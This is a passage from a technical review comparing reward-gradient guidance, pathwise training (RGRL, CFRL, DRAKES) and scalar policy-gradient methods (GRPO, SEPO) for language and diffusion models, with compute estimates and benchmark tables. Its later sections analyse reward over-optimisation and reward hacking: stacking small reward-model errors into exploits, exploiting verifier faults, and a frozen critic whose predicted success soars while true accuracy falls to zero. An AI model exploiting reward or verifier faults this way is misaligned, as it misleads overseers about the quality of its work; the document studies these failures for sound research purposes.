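Each guidance step runs forwards and backwards through both networks, which takes 4 × 11 billion × 500 = 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Twenty steps take 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training therefore uses less total compute than guidance after about 20,000 responses. Longer responses don't change this number, because they increase the compute for training and guidance in the same proportion.

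The next table repeats the calculation for other ways of improving individual responses. The ∇-Reasoner row uses the total that Wang and colleagues measured on 83 AMC problems, with responses limited to 1,024 tokens. The other rows use the assumptions above.

| Method | Extra FLOP per response | Responses before training costs less |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 110,000 |
| Guidance with 20 gradient steps | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 20,000 |
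| Steering with 256 rollouts | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3,200 |
| ∇-Reasoner, as measured | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3,000 |

∇-Reasoner costs about seven times as much as the simple estimate because it repeats the 20-step loop at several positions and generates new continuations.

These numbers rest on the assumption that training and guidance produce equally good responses, and they include only one successful training run. If finding suitable settings took ten runs, the 20,000 would rise to 200,000. The amount of arithmetic is also an imperfect measure of time and money, as the ∇-Reasoner timings showed.

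Even 200,000 responses is a small number for a widely used model with one reward, since a service that produces a million responses a day would reach it in about five hours. Someone who needs answers to only 500 questions would spend less on guidance than on training.

Personal rewards change the calculation because each would need its own training run. A person who asks 20 questions a day would take almost three years to reach 20,000 responses. Training only steering vectors would make thousands of personal versions easy to store, but the trainer would still need to generate the rollouts and run backpropagation through the frozen network. Under the same assumptions, each training run would use only about 22 percent less compute.

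## Do reward gradients beat scalar rewards when both train the same model?

Testing the effect of the gradient alone requires two methods that each update the weights of the same model, ideally with the same reward. The comparison of ∇-Reasoner with GRPO is not such a test.

Image researchers developed both kinds of method first. DDPO (Black et al., 2023) treats every denoising step as an action and uses a score-function estimate, so it works with any reward. DRaFT and AlignProp, from later the same year, backpropagate a differentiable reward through the denoising steps into the weights. Tejaswi et al. cite work of this second kind as evidence that models learn more from each sample when trained with reward gradients. Scalar methods have also kept developing. Flow-GRPO applied GRPO to newer image models. DiffusionNFT adds noise to finished images and trains the model towards the high-reward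 ones and away from the others, so it needs neither a reward gradient nor the probability of the sampling path. *GuidanceNFT* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) extended this method and raised the image model SD3.5-M's score from 0.64 to 0.88 on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement.

### RGRL: training on guided responses

Tejaswi and colleagues use reward gradients indirectly to train a diffusion language model. Their method, Reward Guided Reinforcement Learning (RGRL), generates four responses to a prompt under EntRGi guidance. It then updates the weights to make all four responses more likely, without using advantages or negative examples. The reward's gradient shapes the responses but is not backpropagated to the weights.

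The comparison method is diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for masked diffusion models that uses only the reward's value. A masked diffusion model has no simple formula for the probability of a whole response, so diffu-GRPO approximates each token's probability from a single forward pass in which every response token is masked (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026, *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*). RGRL uses the same approximation, so both methods share its errors.

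Both methods trained Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B for 500 steps on prompts from two collections of user conversations, WildChat-IF and LMSYS-Chat. A model with 0.6 billion parameters provided the reward. At equal step counts, RGRL's average reward was higher in all four settings, by up to 0.90 points with Dream on WildChat-IF and up to 0.52 with LLaDA. The gains were smallest on a third collection, where the starting reward was higher. Tejaswi and colleagues describe the 0.90 points as a 70 percent improvement, but the reward scale has no natural zero, so this percentage has the same flaw as their 33 percent for guidance.

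RGRL learns more per response than diffu-GRPO, but it took longer to reach a given reward in three of the four settings because of the extra passes through the reward model. The exception was Dream on WildChat-IF, where RGRL was about 1.6 times faster.

Even the advantage at equal steps may come partly from guidance during sampling rather than from training. The reported metric is the average reward of the four responses generated for each prompt, and RGRL generates its responses under guidance. If the curves plot the training rollouts, they include the immediate effect of guidance, which would disappear when users sampled from the trained model without it. In the earlier throughput test, guidance with one update per step raised Dream's average reward by 0.35 under the same reward model, without any training. That test used different prompts, so subtracting 0.35 from 0.90 would be too precise,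 but the effect isn't negligible.

The two methods also pursue different objectives, since Diffu-GRPO penalized drift from the original model and RGRL did not. In the three-answer example, suppose that guidance samples exactly from π* with λ = 2. Training the model to match these samples raises its success rate from 30 to 76 percent. The next round guides the updated model instead of the original, so it multiplies the odds of success by e² again and raises the rate to 96 percent. A third round raises it to 99 percent. Real updates are much smaller, but without a penalty they accumulate in the same way.

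The same reward model supplied both the gradients and the scores. The comparison is a fair test of optimisation, since diffu-GRPO trained on that reward model too, but it isn't evidence of better responses. Tejaswi and colleagues used their separate judge only to assess guidance with fixed weights, not the models that RGRL trained.

### The case for policy gradients in discrete diffusion

In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, Zekri and Boullé (2025) argue for using policy gradients with scalar rewards, because pathwise methods such as Gumbel-softmax need a differentiable reward and, at scale, a lot of memory.

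The difficulty for a policy gradient is the missing formula for the probability q(x) of a sequence. Some discrete diffusion models output ratios instead, s(x, y) = q(y)/q(x), which compare a sequence x with others. These ratios are enough to recover the gradient of the log-probability, because all probabilities sum to one:

Σ s(x, y) = Σ q(y)/q(x) = 1/q(x)

The sum runs over every sequence y, including x itself. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

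∇log q(x) = −Σ q(y) ∇log s(x, y)

In the three-answer example, dividing each answer's probability by the correct answer's gives 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, 0.3/0.3 = 1 and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. These ratios add up to 3.33, and 1/3.33 is the correct answer's probability of 0.3.

For text, the network outputs ratios only for sequences that differ from x in one token, and it doesn't output q(y). Zekri and Boullé's method, SEPO, estimates q(y) by drawing further samples near each y and weighting them. This estimate is biased, but the bias vanishes as the number of samples grows. Policy gradients therefore lose some of their main advantage over pathwise methods when applied to diffusion models, which don't compute the log-probability of a response exactly as autoregressive models do.

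SEPO nevertheless outperformed DRAKES, a reward-gradient method by Wang, Uehara and colleagues, at designing 200-letter DNA sequences that strongly activate a gene in liver cells. Both methods started from the same diffusion model. DRAKES backpropagates a reward network's prediction through Gumbel-softmax samples. The table shows the activity predicted by a separate network, the share of sequences with a second desired property (accessibility in the cell), the correlation of three-letter patterns with those in real DNA, and the log-likelihood under the original model.

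| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible | Pattern correlation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 | −261.0 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 | −264.0 |
| DRAKES without a drift penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 | −281.6 |
| SEPO | 7.55 | 99.5% | 0.50 | −243.8 |

With its penalty, DRAKES stays closest to real DNA by the pattern measure but has lower activity, so part of SEPO's lead could come from drifting further from real DNA. But even without the penalty, DRAKES does worse than SEPO on all four measures. Zekri and Boullé don't match the methods' computing budgets, and SEPO's extra sampling for every neighbouring sequence takes a lot of computation. The result still shows that differentiating the reward doesn't guarantee better performance.

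On text, SEPO trained a diffusion language model using a GPT-2-based reward model. GPT-3.5 preferred the trained models' responses to the original model's in 64 to 76 percent of comparisons over 153 prompts. The experiment did not compare SEPO with a reward-gradient method.

### CFRL: a gradient for a verifier

RGRL and DRAKES both need a differentiable reward. The method of Han and colleagues, CFRL, obtains a pathwise gradient even though its reward is a pass-or-fail verifier. It uses a language model called ELF, with 105 million parameters, that works on continuous token embeddings until the very end. ELF starts from random noise z₀. At each step, the network predicts the finished embeddings x, and the sampler moves part of the way towards them and adds fresh noise ε:

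zₖ = λₖ zₖ₋₁ + ηₖ xₖ₋₁ + ψₖ ε

The sampler's settings determine λₖ, ηₖ and ψₖ. After the last step, typically the 64th, a linear layer converts each embedding into a token, and the verifier checks the text.

Everything before that conversion is differentiable, but the verifier's output on the finished text is a step function with no useful slope. The probability of success, however, changes smoothly with the unfinished state. Suppose the state is a single number z, the remaining steps add noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts any total above 0. At z = −1 the probability of success is 0.16 and its slope is 0.24, so a small increase in z raises the probability by about 0.24 times that increase. Han and colleagues train a critic to predict the probability of success from unfinished states, then differentiate the critic instead of the verifier.

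One training iteration works as follows:

1. The trainer picks a step at random from the middle of the process and runs the sampler up to it without recording gradients.
2. It runs the network once with gradients, forms the next state, and passes that state to the critic.
3. It backpropagates the critic's output through this one step into the weights.
4. It generates fresh responses to the end, has the verifier check them, and refits the critic's final layers to the verdicts.

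The first three steps follow stochastic value gradients, which Heess and colleagues introduced for continuous control in 2015. Differentiating one step is enough because the critic accounts for the rest of the process on average. The weights affect the expected reward through each network call, and the full gradient is the sum of these contributions, so a randomly chosen step gives an estimate of the sum. Differentiating only one step also keeps memory use constant however many steps the sampler takes.

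The restriction to middle steps reflects when the critic's slope is informative. Han and colleagues tested the critic on Game24 with groups of eight attempts at the same problem, some successful and some not. At the first of 64 steps, the attempt it ranked highest succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a random pick. By step 32, its top-ranked attempt succeeded 96 percent of the time. Near the end, the outcome is almost settled, and the slope again carries little information.

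### Accuracy on four puzzles

Han and colleagues tested CFRL on four tasks with exact verifiers. In Countdown and Game24, the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, which is always 24 in Game24. In Knights-and-Knaves, it must work out which characters tell the truth and which lie, and in Sudoku it must fill in the standard 9 × 9 grid. They first trained ELF on worked solutions to each task, then continued training with either a score-function method or one of two pathwise methods. The score-function method uses group-relative advantages, as GRPO does, with the verifier's output as the reward. The pathwise methods differ only in the critic. The pooled critic averages the features of all positions and makes one prediction, while the token-wise critic makes a prediction at each position and combines them.

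| Training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights-and-Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 42.8% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% |
| Score-function | 42.6% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 47.4% |
| Pathwise, pooled critic | 47.4% | 64.1% | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| Pathwise, token-wise critic | 49.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 58.2% |

The token-wise critic beats the score-function method by 6 to 11 points on three tasks. On Sudoku it leads by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, since each test set has about 1,000 problems (800 for Game24), giving a standard error of about 1.5 points. The pooled critic does worse than the score-function method on Sudoku.

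A stronger scalar baseline narrows the gap. When Han and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch with PPO's ratio and clipping, the score-function method reached about 50 percent on Game24 and 74 percent on Knights-and-Knaves, but the token-wise critic still scored higher.

The pathwise runs also used more computation. On all tasks but Sudoku they made 4 to 6 million network calls, compared with 1.2 million for the score-function runs, mainly because the score-function method trained with a shorter 16-step sampler. Giving it the 64-step sampler hardly helped, with gains over the supervised model of 0.1 points on Countdown and 3.5 on Game24. The two methods were closer in the number of verifier verdicts they used. The score-function runs used about 77,000, while the pathwise runs, including the critic's preliminary training, used about 64,000 on three tasks and 112,000 on Countdown. The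 critic's advantage on Game24 and Knights-and-Knaves therefore doesn't come from using more verdicts.

The Knights-and-Knaves result provides little evidence about the best way to train a model for that task. Han and colleagues deliberately started from an early supervised checkpoint, and four more passes over the same training data would have raised the model's accuracy to 99.7 percent.

### Do independent gradient estimates agree?

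Many differences between the training recipes could explain the results in the accuracy table. To isolate the effect of the estimator, Han and colleagues measured both estimators on the same rollouts of the supervised Game24 model, before any reinforcement learning. They split the rollouts at random into two halves, averaged the gradients in each half, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The cosine is 1 if the averages point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

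If g is the estimator's true average and v is the variance of each half's average, the cosine is roughly

|g|² / (|g|² + v)

An estimator dominated by noise gives a cosine near 0, and more rollouts reduce v and push the cosine towards 1.

| Estimator | 1,024 rollouts | 2,048 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function, flow model | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Pathwise, token-wise critic | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GRPO on GPT-2 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

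With 256 rollouts, the pathwise estimate had a cosine of 0.79, so by the formula the noise variance v was 0.27 times the squared signal |g|². With 1,024 rollouts v is four times smaller, and with 2,048 it is eight times smaller, so the formula predicts cosines of 0.94 and 0.97, which match the measurements. The score-function estimate for the flow model looked the same as a control whose true average is zero. If its true cosine with 2,048 rollouts is below 0.1, the noise variance is more than nine times the squared signal.

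Both estimators multiply the network's derivative by another quantity, and they differ only in that quantity. The score-function estimate uses the advantage times the random noise that the sampler added. A Game24 response has 56 positions with 512 numbers each, or 28,672 random numbers per step, and every one of them enters the estimate whether or not it affected the answer. Suppose the reward is 1 if one particular number is positive and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 1, the true derivative for that number is 0.4. Each of the other 28,671 has a derivative of zero but contributes a variance of 0.25, so the error vector has a length of about 85. Reducing that length to 0.4 by averaging would take about 45,000 rollouts. A perfect critic has zero slope for the irrelevant numbers, so they add no noise. These figures would differ in real training, because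 many numbers affect a real answer and all of them share the network's weights, but irrelevant numbers would still add noise to the score-function estimate.

Agreement between halves measures noise but not correctness, because a critic with a consistent error would produce gradients that agree perfectly and point the wrong way. Han and colleagues therefore moved the supervised model one step along each average gradient from 1,024 rollouts, scaled as the AdamW optimiser would scale it, and measured accuracy on new problems. They expressed the step length as a fraction of the distance a full training run moves the weights. The table gives the change in accuracy on Game24, in percentage points.

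| Step length | Pathwise | Score-function | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| 1/4 | +4.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| 1/2 | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

One pathwise step recovered about 4 points, so the direction is useful as well as reproducible. On Countdown, pathwise steps of the three larger sizes gained 2.6 to 3.9 points, while score-function steps gained at most 0.4 at any size. The score-function gains on Game24 are small, but the 95 percent interval at 1/16 runs from 0.2 to 1.7, which may reflect a weak signal that didn't show up in the cosine.

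AdamW's scaling was essential. More than 90 percent of each gradient's squared length lay in 1 percent of the weights. Without this scaling, a pathwise step of length 1/2 cut accuracy from 43 percent to zero.

Both tests give the pathwise estimate an advantage because its critic had already learned from 16,000 verified Game24 rollouts. A pathwise gradient from 1,024 rollouts therefore draws on about 17,000 verification results, while the score-function gradient draws on 1,024. Part of the pathwise estimate's low noise comes from the earlier results, which shaped the critic's weights. Retaining this information is useful, since a policy gradient uses a batch for a step or two and then discards it, but the benefit comes from learning a critic as much as from differentiating one. A test with a critic that only supplied baselines, as in PPO, would separate the two effects.

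### Why does a critic for each token work better?

The token-wise critic reached 58.2 percent on Game24, compared with 51.2 percent for the pooled critic. Han and colleagues' measurements don't support the obvious explanation that the token-wise critic finds the faulty tokens. At every position, it is trained to predict the verdict on the whole response. Within incorrect Sudoku grids, its prediction was lower for a wrong cell than for a right one only 56 to 63 percent of the time, when chance would give 50.

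When the model is fixed, the two critics also predict success equally well, and the weight updates they would produce have a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.90. But when Han and colleagues swapped the critics after 250 iterations of training, each model ended near the level typical of its new critic. The difference arises from how the critics behave as the model changes, and its exact cause is still unknown.

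The full recipe maximises the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than the probability p that the critic predicts. Switching to p reduced the best Game24 accuracy by 4 points. The gradient of p equals the gradient of the log-odds times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.98, so maximising p gives little weight to states whose outcome is nearly decided. The objective that worked better therefore differs from the expected reward, even if the critic is perfect.

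### Guided sampling and self-training

CFRL's improvement depends partly on the sampler used in training. On Countdown, the same checkpoint improved from 42.8 to 50.5 percent with the 64-step sampler, but only from 23.8 to 24.3 percent with the 16-step sampler. To carry the gain over to other samplers, Han and colleagues added a self-training loop. The model attempts 50,000 new problems, the verifier selects the correct answers, and supervised training on those answers updates the network at all noise levels, not only those that one sampler visits.

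For some rounds, the critic also guides the sampling. The sampler starts four attempts per problem, and at step 8 of 16 it keeps the attempt whose lowest predicted success across positions is highest. At every step it also moves the embeddings slightly along the critic's gradient, the same derivative that trained the weights. This changes individual responses, and supervised training then updates the weights on them, much as in RGRL. Unlike RGRL, the loop discards every response that the verifier rejects.

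| Countdown model | 16-step sampler | 64-step sampler | Problems solved in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 24.3% | 50.5% | |
| + two ordinary rounds | 40.8% | 46.0% | 31,200 |
| + two more ordinary rounds | 41.1% | 45.5% | 31,300 |
| + two guided rounds instead | 45.6% | 51.4% | 37,800 |
| Supervised model + four ordinary rounds | 42.7% | 46.4% | 31,200 |

Self-training nearly doubled accuracy with the fast sampler, with or without reinforcement learning. After two ordinary rounds, the model trained with the critic was no better than the supervised model after four. In the guided rounds, the critic-trained model solved about 6,000 more of the practice problems, which gave the supervised step harder examples to learn from and restored the model's lead. Han and colleagues didn't test selecting among four attempts separately from the gradient nudges, so the recovery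 could have come mostly from selection, as in best-of-N.

On Knights-and-Knaves, the critic-trained model reached 99.1 percent after five ordinary rounds, and the supervised model reached 99.6 percent. The verifier helped there by filtering the training data, and neither kind of reward gradient was necessary.

### Scalar rewards with token actions

Han and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an autoregressive model with 124 million parameters, on the same tasks. After supervised training, they used reinforcement learning with GRPO advantages and PPO clipping, treating each token choice as an action. This raised accuracy from 45.1 to 60.9 percent on Countdown and from 28.0 to 46.7 percent on Game24. These gains of 15.8 and 18.7 points are larger than the flow model's gains of 6.9 and 14.2 points with the token-wise critic. GPT-2 used twice as many rollouts as the flow model's score-function run,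 but it had already gained about 14 and 19 points by the halfway point, when the number of rollouts was equal.

Scalar rewards were weak when the sampled actions were tens of thousands of noise values per step, most of which had little to do with the answer, but they aren't weak in general. GPT-2 makes one choice per token, and each choice is part of the answer that the verifier checks. Its gradient estimates were still noisy, with a cosine of 0.34 at 2,048 rollouts on Game24, but they had enough signal to improve the model over hundreds of small steps.

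GPT-2 gained nothing on the other two tasks. It had little room to improve on Knights-and-Knaves, where it already solved 92.7 percent of puzzles after supervised training. On Sudoku it solved fewer than 1 percent, so nearly all its groups of attempts would give no gradient.

The flow model's poor result doesn't rule out every scalar method for flow models either. Liu and colleagues' GuidanceNFT adds new noise to finished responses and uses the rewards to weight a regression, instead of multiplying rewards by the sampler's noise. It uses no critic or reward gradient. On a larger ELF model built on Qwen, it solved more GSM8K problems than standard NFT's best checkpoint at every reported number of attempts. Han and colleagues don't include a method of this type in their comparison.

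The diffusion result is even weaker evidence. Diffu-GRPO improved LLaDA-8B by less than 3 points on each of the four puzzles, but Han and colleagues trained LLaDA only through LoRA, on tasks that were new to it. They make no claim about what masked diffusion models could achieve. Diffu-GRPO also uses approximate token probabilities, which may limit it as much as the scalar reward does.

None of these experiments applies both kinds of gradient to an autoregressive model. Nel's GRADE does, but only for film reviews of up to 64 tokens and with the weak baselines discussed earlier. CFRL's approach doesn't transfer directly to a model like GPT-2. ELF converts embeddings into tokens only once, after all the steps that the critic's gradient can pass through. GPT-2 selects a discrete token at every position and feeds it back as input, so a critic placed between two tokens would still need a soft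 token or a straight-through estimate to pass its gradient into the weights.

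## Does following the gradient make a faulty reward easier to exploit?

Much of the evidence so far consists of scores from the same reward model the method optimised. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a better response. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses levels off or falls. Following the gradient could cause this sooner, because the gradient gives the change to a response that raises the score fastest, whether or not that change improves the response.

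### Why a gradient could find more faults

Following the gradient can combine many tiny reward errors into a large one. Suppose a reward model's score has a slope of 0.01 along each of the 819,200 embedding numbers in a 200-token response, and these slopes are unrelated to quality. A random change of length 1 typically alters the score by about 0.01, because most of the small effects cancel. A change of the same length along the gradient raises the score by 0.01 × √819,200 = 9.05, because all the effects add up. Much of that gain can disappear when the method converts the embeddings back into real tokens.

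Guidance through soft tokens also depends on reward model errors that don't affect a policy gradient. In the earlier three-token example, two reward models agreed on every real response but gave opposite soft gradients. The policy gradient would be the same under both, because it uses only the reward model's scores on real text.

Guidance can also produce a response that the model would almost never sample. Suppose an exploit consists of 20 particular tokens, each with an independent probability of 0.1 at its position. Sampling produces all 20 once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. Guidance adjusts all 20 positions at once, and the low probability of each token shrinks only that token's derivative. This works if every token adds a little to the score, but not if the score rises only when all 20 are present, because the local gradient then doesn't point toward the exploit.

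### Why sampling is only a temporary limit

When each token adds a little to the score, a policy gradient can reach the same exploit in stages. Rollouts that contain a few of the tokens score higher than the others, so the updated model writes those tokens more often.

In the earlier example, a model outputs one number, normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1. Suppose the reward is the number itself, but true quality falls once the number exceeds 4. The best of 8 samples averages 1.4 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2, so best-of-N sampling rarely causes harm. Following the reward's gradient for 100 steps of 0.1 moves a response by 10, far into the region where the reward is wrong. A policy gradient that adjusts the distribution's mean also moves it to 10 in 100 steps of 0.1, because the slope of the expected reward with respect to the mean is also 1. Best-of-N stays within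 the original model's usual range because it always samples from that model, whereas a policy gradient samples from the updated model after each step.

A penalty for unlikely text stops both methods. With λ = 2, as before, guidance stops at 2 and training moves the mean to 2. In this example, the penalty determines how far the optimisation goes, regardless of the type of gradient.

∇-Reasoner includes such a likelihood term, and it rejects a new candidate unless the finished text scores higher. This filters out tokens that the gradient favored but that lower the score. It can't filter out real text that the reward model scores too highly, because the same reward model provides the score. EntRGi has no likelihood term and relies on taking few gradient steps and on fresh predictions from the diffusion model after each token.

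### More gradient steps in EntRGi

Tejaswi and colleagues tested how many gradient steps EntRGi can take before quality suffers. They varied the number of updates per denoising step from one to five, with reward models of three sizes. The table averages their results over the three models, and the reward is for the best of four finished responses.

| Updates per step | RewardBench-2: reward | Judge | JudgeBench: reward | Judge | RM-Bench: reward | Judge |
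|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.05 | 4.28 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 7.55 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 4.27 | 4.44 | 3.96 | 7.68 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 6.52 | 4.26 | 4.66 | 4.02 | 7.89 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 6.66 | 4.30 | 4.82 | 3.96 | 8.05 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 6.79 | 4.31 | 4.61 | 3.96 | 7.94 | 4.03 |

In Tejaswi and colleagues' results, the judge's score fell by 0.09 on RM-Bench between four and five updates, stayed the same on JudgeBench and rose slightly on RewardBench-2. The fall on RM-Bench is probably real, since it occurred with all three reward models. But the overall effect is much smaller than the collapse they describe beyond four updates.

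However, this isn't a clear case of over-optimisation, because the average reward on RM-Bench also fell. One possible explanation is that the fifth update raised the score of the blended embeddings without improving the finished text. The comparison between one update and five fits the definition of over-optimisation better. On RM-Bench the reward rose by 0.39 while the judge's score fell by 0.05, and on JudgeBench the reward rose by 0.30 while the judge's score didn't change. The tests stopped at five updates, so a real collapse could still occur with more.

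The size of the reward model also seems to matter. Compared with unguided best-of-four, APS guidance with the smallest reward model raised the best reward on RM-Bench from 4.09 to 4.21 but lowered the judge's score from 4.01 to 3.95. With the largest, the judge's scores were nearly equal, at 4.05 and 4.06. These comparisons could miss some faults, because the judge, the reward models and the diffusion model all derive from the Qwen family and may share weaknesses.

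Stronger guidance can fail much more severely, as the high-scoring dashes from TESS 2 showed.

### Over-optimisation with a scalar reward

Policy gradients over-optimise reward models without differentiating them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that quality first improves and then declines, and later work found the same.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert and gave each story written feedback and a score out of 100. Training directly on these scores raised them by 39 points.

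Ye and Benton then used cheaper graders to supply the rewards during training. The expert checked the results and also provided the assessments used to train some of the graders. When an unmodified Qwen3-8B graded the stories, the expert's score rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. The best checkpoint before the decline achieved 8 percent of the possible gain, or about 3 points.

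Two other graders learned from the expert's assessments of 20,000 stories, plus 10,000 more at each later update. One learned to predict only the expert's score, and training against it led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update. The other learned to write out the expert's full assessment before giving a score, and training against it achieved the whole 39-point gain, even with 800 steps between updates.

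Both graders gave GRPO only a number, so the difference can't come from access to a gradient. A reward model's training can therefore strongly affect how soon a policy gradient exploits it. The evidence is limited to one or two runs per method, and Ye and Benton tested the score-only grader only on story writing. The expert's own scores were also an imperfect target. Longer training on them made the stories lose their variety, so the researchers chose a stopping point by hand.

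They also derive an approximate condition for a proxy reward to help. For a small step of size η,

change in expert reward ≈ η E[R_expert × A_proxy]

where R_expert is the expert's score and A_proxy is the advantage computed from the grader's score. Suppose a model writes two stories equally often, with proxy advantages of 1 and −1. If the expert gives them 70 and 60, the average product is 5, so training helps. If later stories with the same advantages get 65 and 75 from the expert, the average is −5 and training does harm.

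The average depends on the stories the model currently writes, so a check before training can't guarantee that the grader will remain useful. Ye and Benton found that graders with a higher initial correlation between proxy and expert advantages usually led to better results, but the correlation fell during training. Sometimes the expert's score fell while the correlation was still positive, so the approximation doesn't always hold.

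### Which reward errors affect a policy gradient?

An incorrect reward isn't always harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by analysing which responses gain probability during training. Their theory covers a simplified model with one prompt, exact gradients and very small steps. If each response has its own logit, that logit changes at the rate

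π(y) × (r(y) − J)

where J is the current expected reward. The factor π(y) means that a rare response gains probability slowly, however high its reward.

Suppose a model gives an honest response that scores 0.5 and, with a small probability p, an exploit that scores 1. During training, p grows at the rate p²(1 − p)², so starting out rare delays the exploit but doesn't prevent it. The probability reaches one half after about 108 units of training time if it starts at 1 percent, and after about 10,000 if it starts at 0.01 percent.

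Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses have little effect over a fixed period of training. The required probability shrinks very quickly as the period grows. For example, if the score error is 1, the vectors representing responses have length 1, and the final probability of any set of responses must be within 0.01 of its value under the correct reward, the proof requires an initial probability below 9 × 10⁻⁷ for one unit of training time and below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for two. The protection can last much longer than the proof guarantees, as the example with the exploit shows.

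Errors are also mostly harmless when they give a response a reward below the model's initial expected reward, because such a response tends to lose probability anyway. The exception is when the response is actually among the best.

Some reward errors speed up learning. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer (true reward 0) with probability 0.6, a partly correct one (0.5) with probability 0.39 and a fully correct one (1) with probability 0.01. The expected reward is 0.205, so the partly correct answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115, but the fully correct answer's logit rises at only 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008. If the partly correct answer wrongly receives a reward of 0, only the fully correct answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that partial credit can do harm when partly correct answers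 are much more common than fully correct ones.

The standard test of reward models counts every wrong ranking equally, so they use this theory to give more weight to harmful errors. The adjusted test was usually better at predicting a language model's quality after training, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Verifiers make errors too. Shang and colleagues point out that checkers for maths usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread an answer, and that unit tests don't cover every case. A model trained with a policy gradient can learn to exploit these faults even though the verifier has no gradient.

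### How can a critic fail when the verifier is correct?

CFRL, Han and colleagues' method, differentiates a critic that predicts the verifier's verdict. The gradient can be wrong even when the verifier is correct, because a critic can predict accurately and still have the wrong slope.

In the earlier example, the true probability of success at z = −1 was 0.16 and its slope was 0.24. Suppose a critic adds an error of 0.01 × sin(100z) to the true probability. Its prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the slope of the error, cos(100z), ranges from −1 to 1. Near z = −1, the critic's slope therefore ranges from about −0.76 to 1.24, and following a negative slope would move the model away from success.

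A critic that only provides a baseline is less risky, because its errors add noise but no bias. In CFRL, by contrast, the verifier's results reach the language model only through the critic.

Han and colleagues trained a model on Game24 without updating the critic. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's log-odds of success on the training problems rose from about 3 (a probability of 95 percent) to more than 80 (virtual certainty). The true success rate on the same problems fell from 78 percent to zero, even though the verifier was correct throughout.

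The next table compares this run with other versions of the critic. The correlation measures how well each critic predicted the verifier's result before reinforcement learning began. Accuracy was 44 percent at that point.

| Critic | Initial correlation | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, final layers updated | 0.93 | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| No updates during training | 0.93 | 49.3% | 0.5% |
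| Whole network updated | 0.93 | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Base network not fine-tuned first | 0.65 | 51.7% | 13.4% |
| Model's previous prediction left out of the input | 0.53 | 47.0% | 12.9% |
| Random starting weights | 0.43 | 37.9% | 4.1% |

Good initial predictions weren't enough to prevent collapse, since the critic that led to the worst collapse started out as accurate as the one that led to the best result. Updating the critic wasn't enough either if it had learned poor features. Han and colleagues also report that the collapse still occurred with a better frozen critic, trained on more rollouts.

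The full method updates the critic's final layers and tests every ten iterations whether the critic still ranks successful attempts above failed ones. If the ranking is too poor, the critic gets extra training. This test doesn't measure the slope. The updates also use results from up to 512 earlier iterations, so the critic learns partly from outdated versions of the model. The method works on these puzzles because the verifier can easily supply new results. For a reward based on people's opinions, each correction would require new human judgements.

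### Comparing the routes at equal distance

A fair comparison would stop both methods at the same distance from the original model, since a method that moves further has more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. The comparisons of GRADE with REINFORCE and of DRAKES with SEPO don't do this. SEPO beat unpenalised DRAKES on both predicted activity and resemblance to real DNA, which fits the idea that reward gradients make a faulty reward easier to exploit. But this is weak evidence because the two methods moved different distances from the original model.

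The single-step test by Han and colleagues does match distance, measured in the weights. They tried both steps scaled by AdamW and steps along the unscaled gradients. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Step lengths are fractions of the distance a full training run covers.

| Step length | Game24: pathwise | Score-function | Countdown: pathwise | Score-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
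| 1/16 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | −13.1 | +0.3 | −6.7 | −0.4 |
| 1/2 | −43.0 | −2.1 | −36.7 | −0.7 |

At each length, the unscaled pathwise step did more damage. Han and colleagues explain that it moves a few weights so far that the critic's predictions no longer apply. In the earlier results, which used AdamW's scaling, pathwise steps mostly did better than score-function steps.

These results don't settle whether pathwise gradients make a faulty reward easier to exploit. Steps of equal length in weight space can change the responses very differently. The score-function gradient was also mostly noise in this test, so a step along it had little systematic effect. A more informative test would give both methods the same frozen reward model, one using its score and the other its gradient, and compare true response quality at equal divergence from the original model.

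### Does the exploit last?

Guidance discards its changes after each response, so an exploit doesn't carry over to later ones. The same exploit can still recur on the next prompt because the reward model hasn't changed. Replacing or switching off the reward model removes the problem at once.

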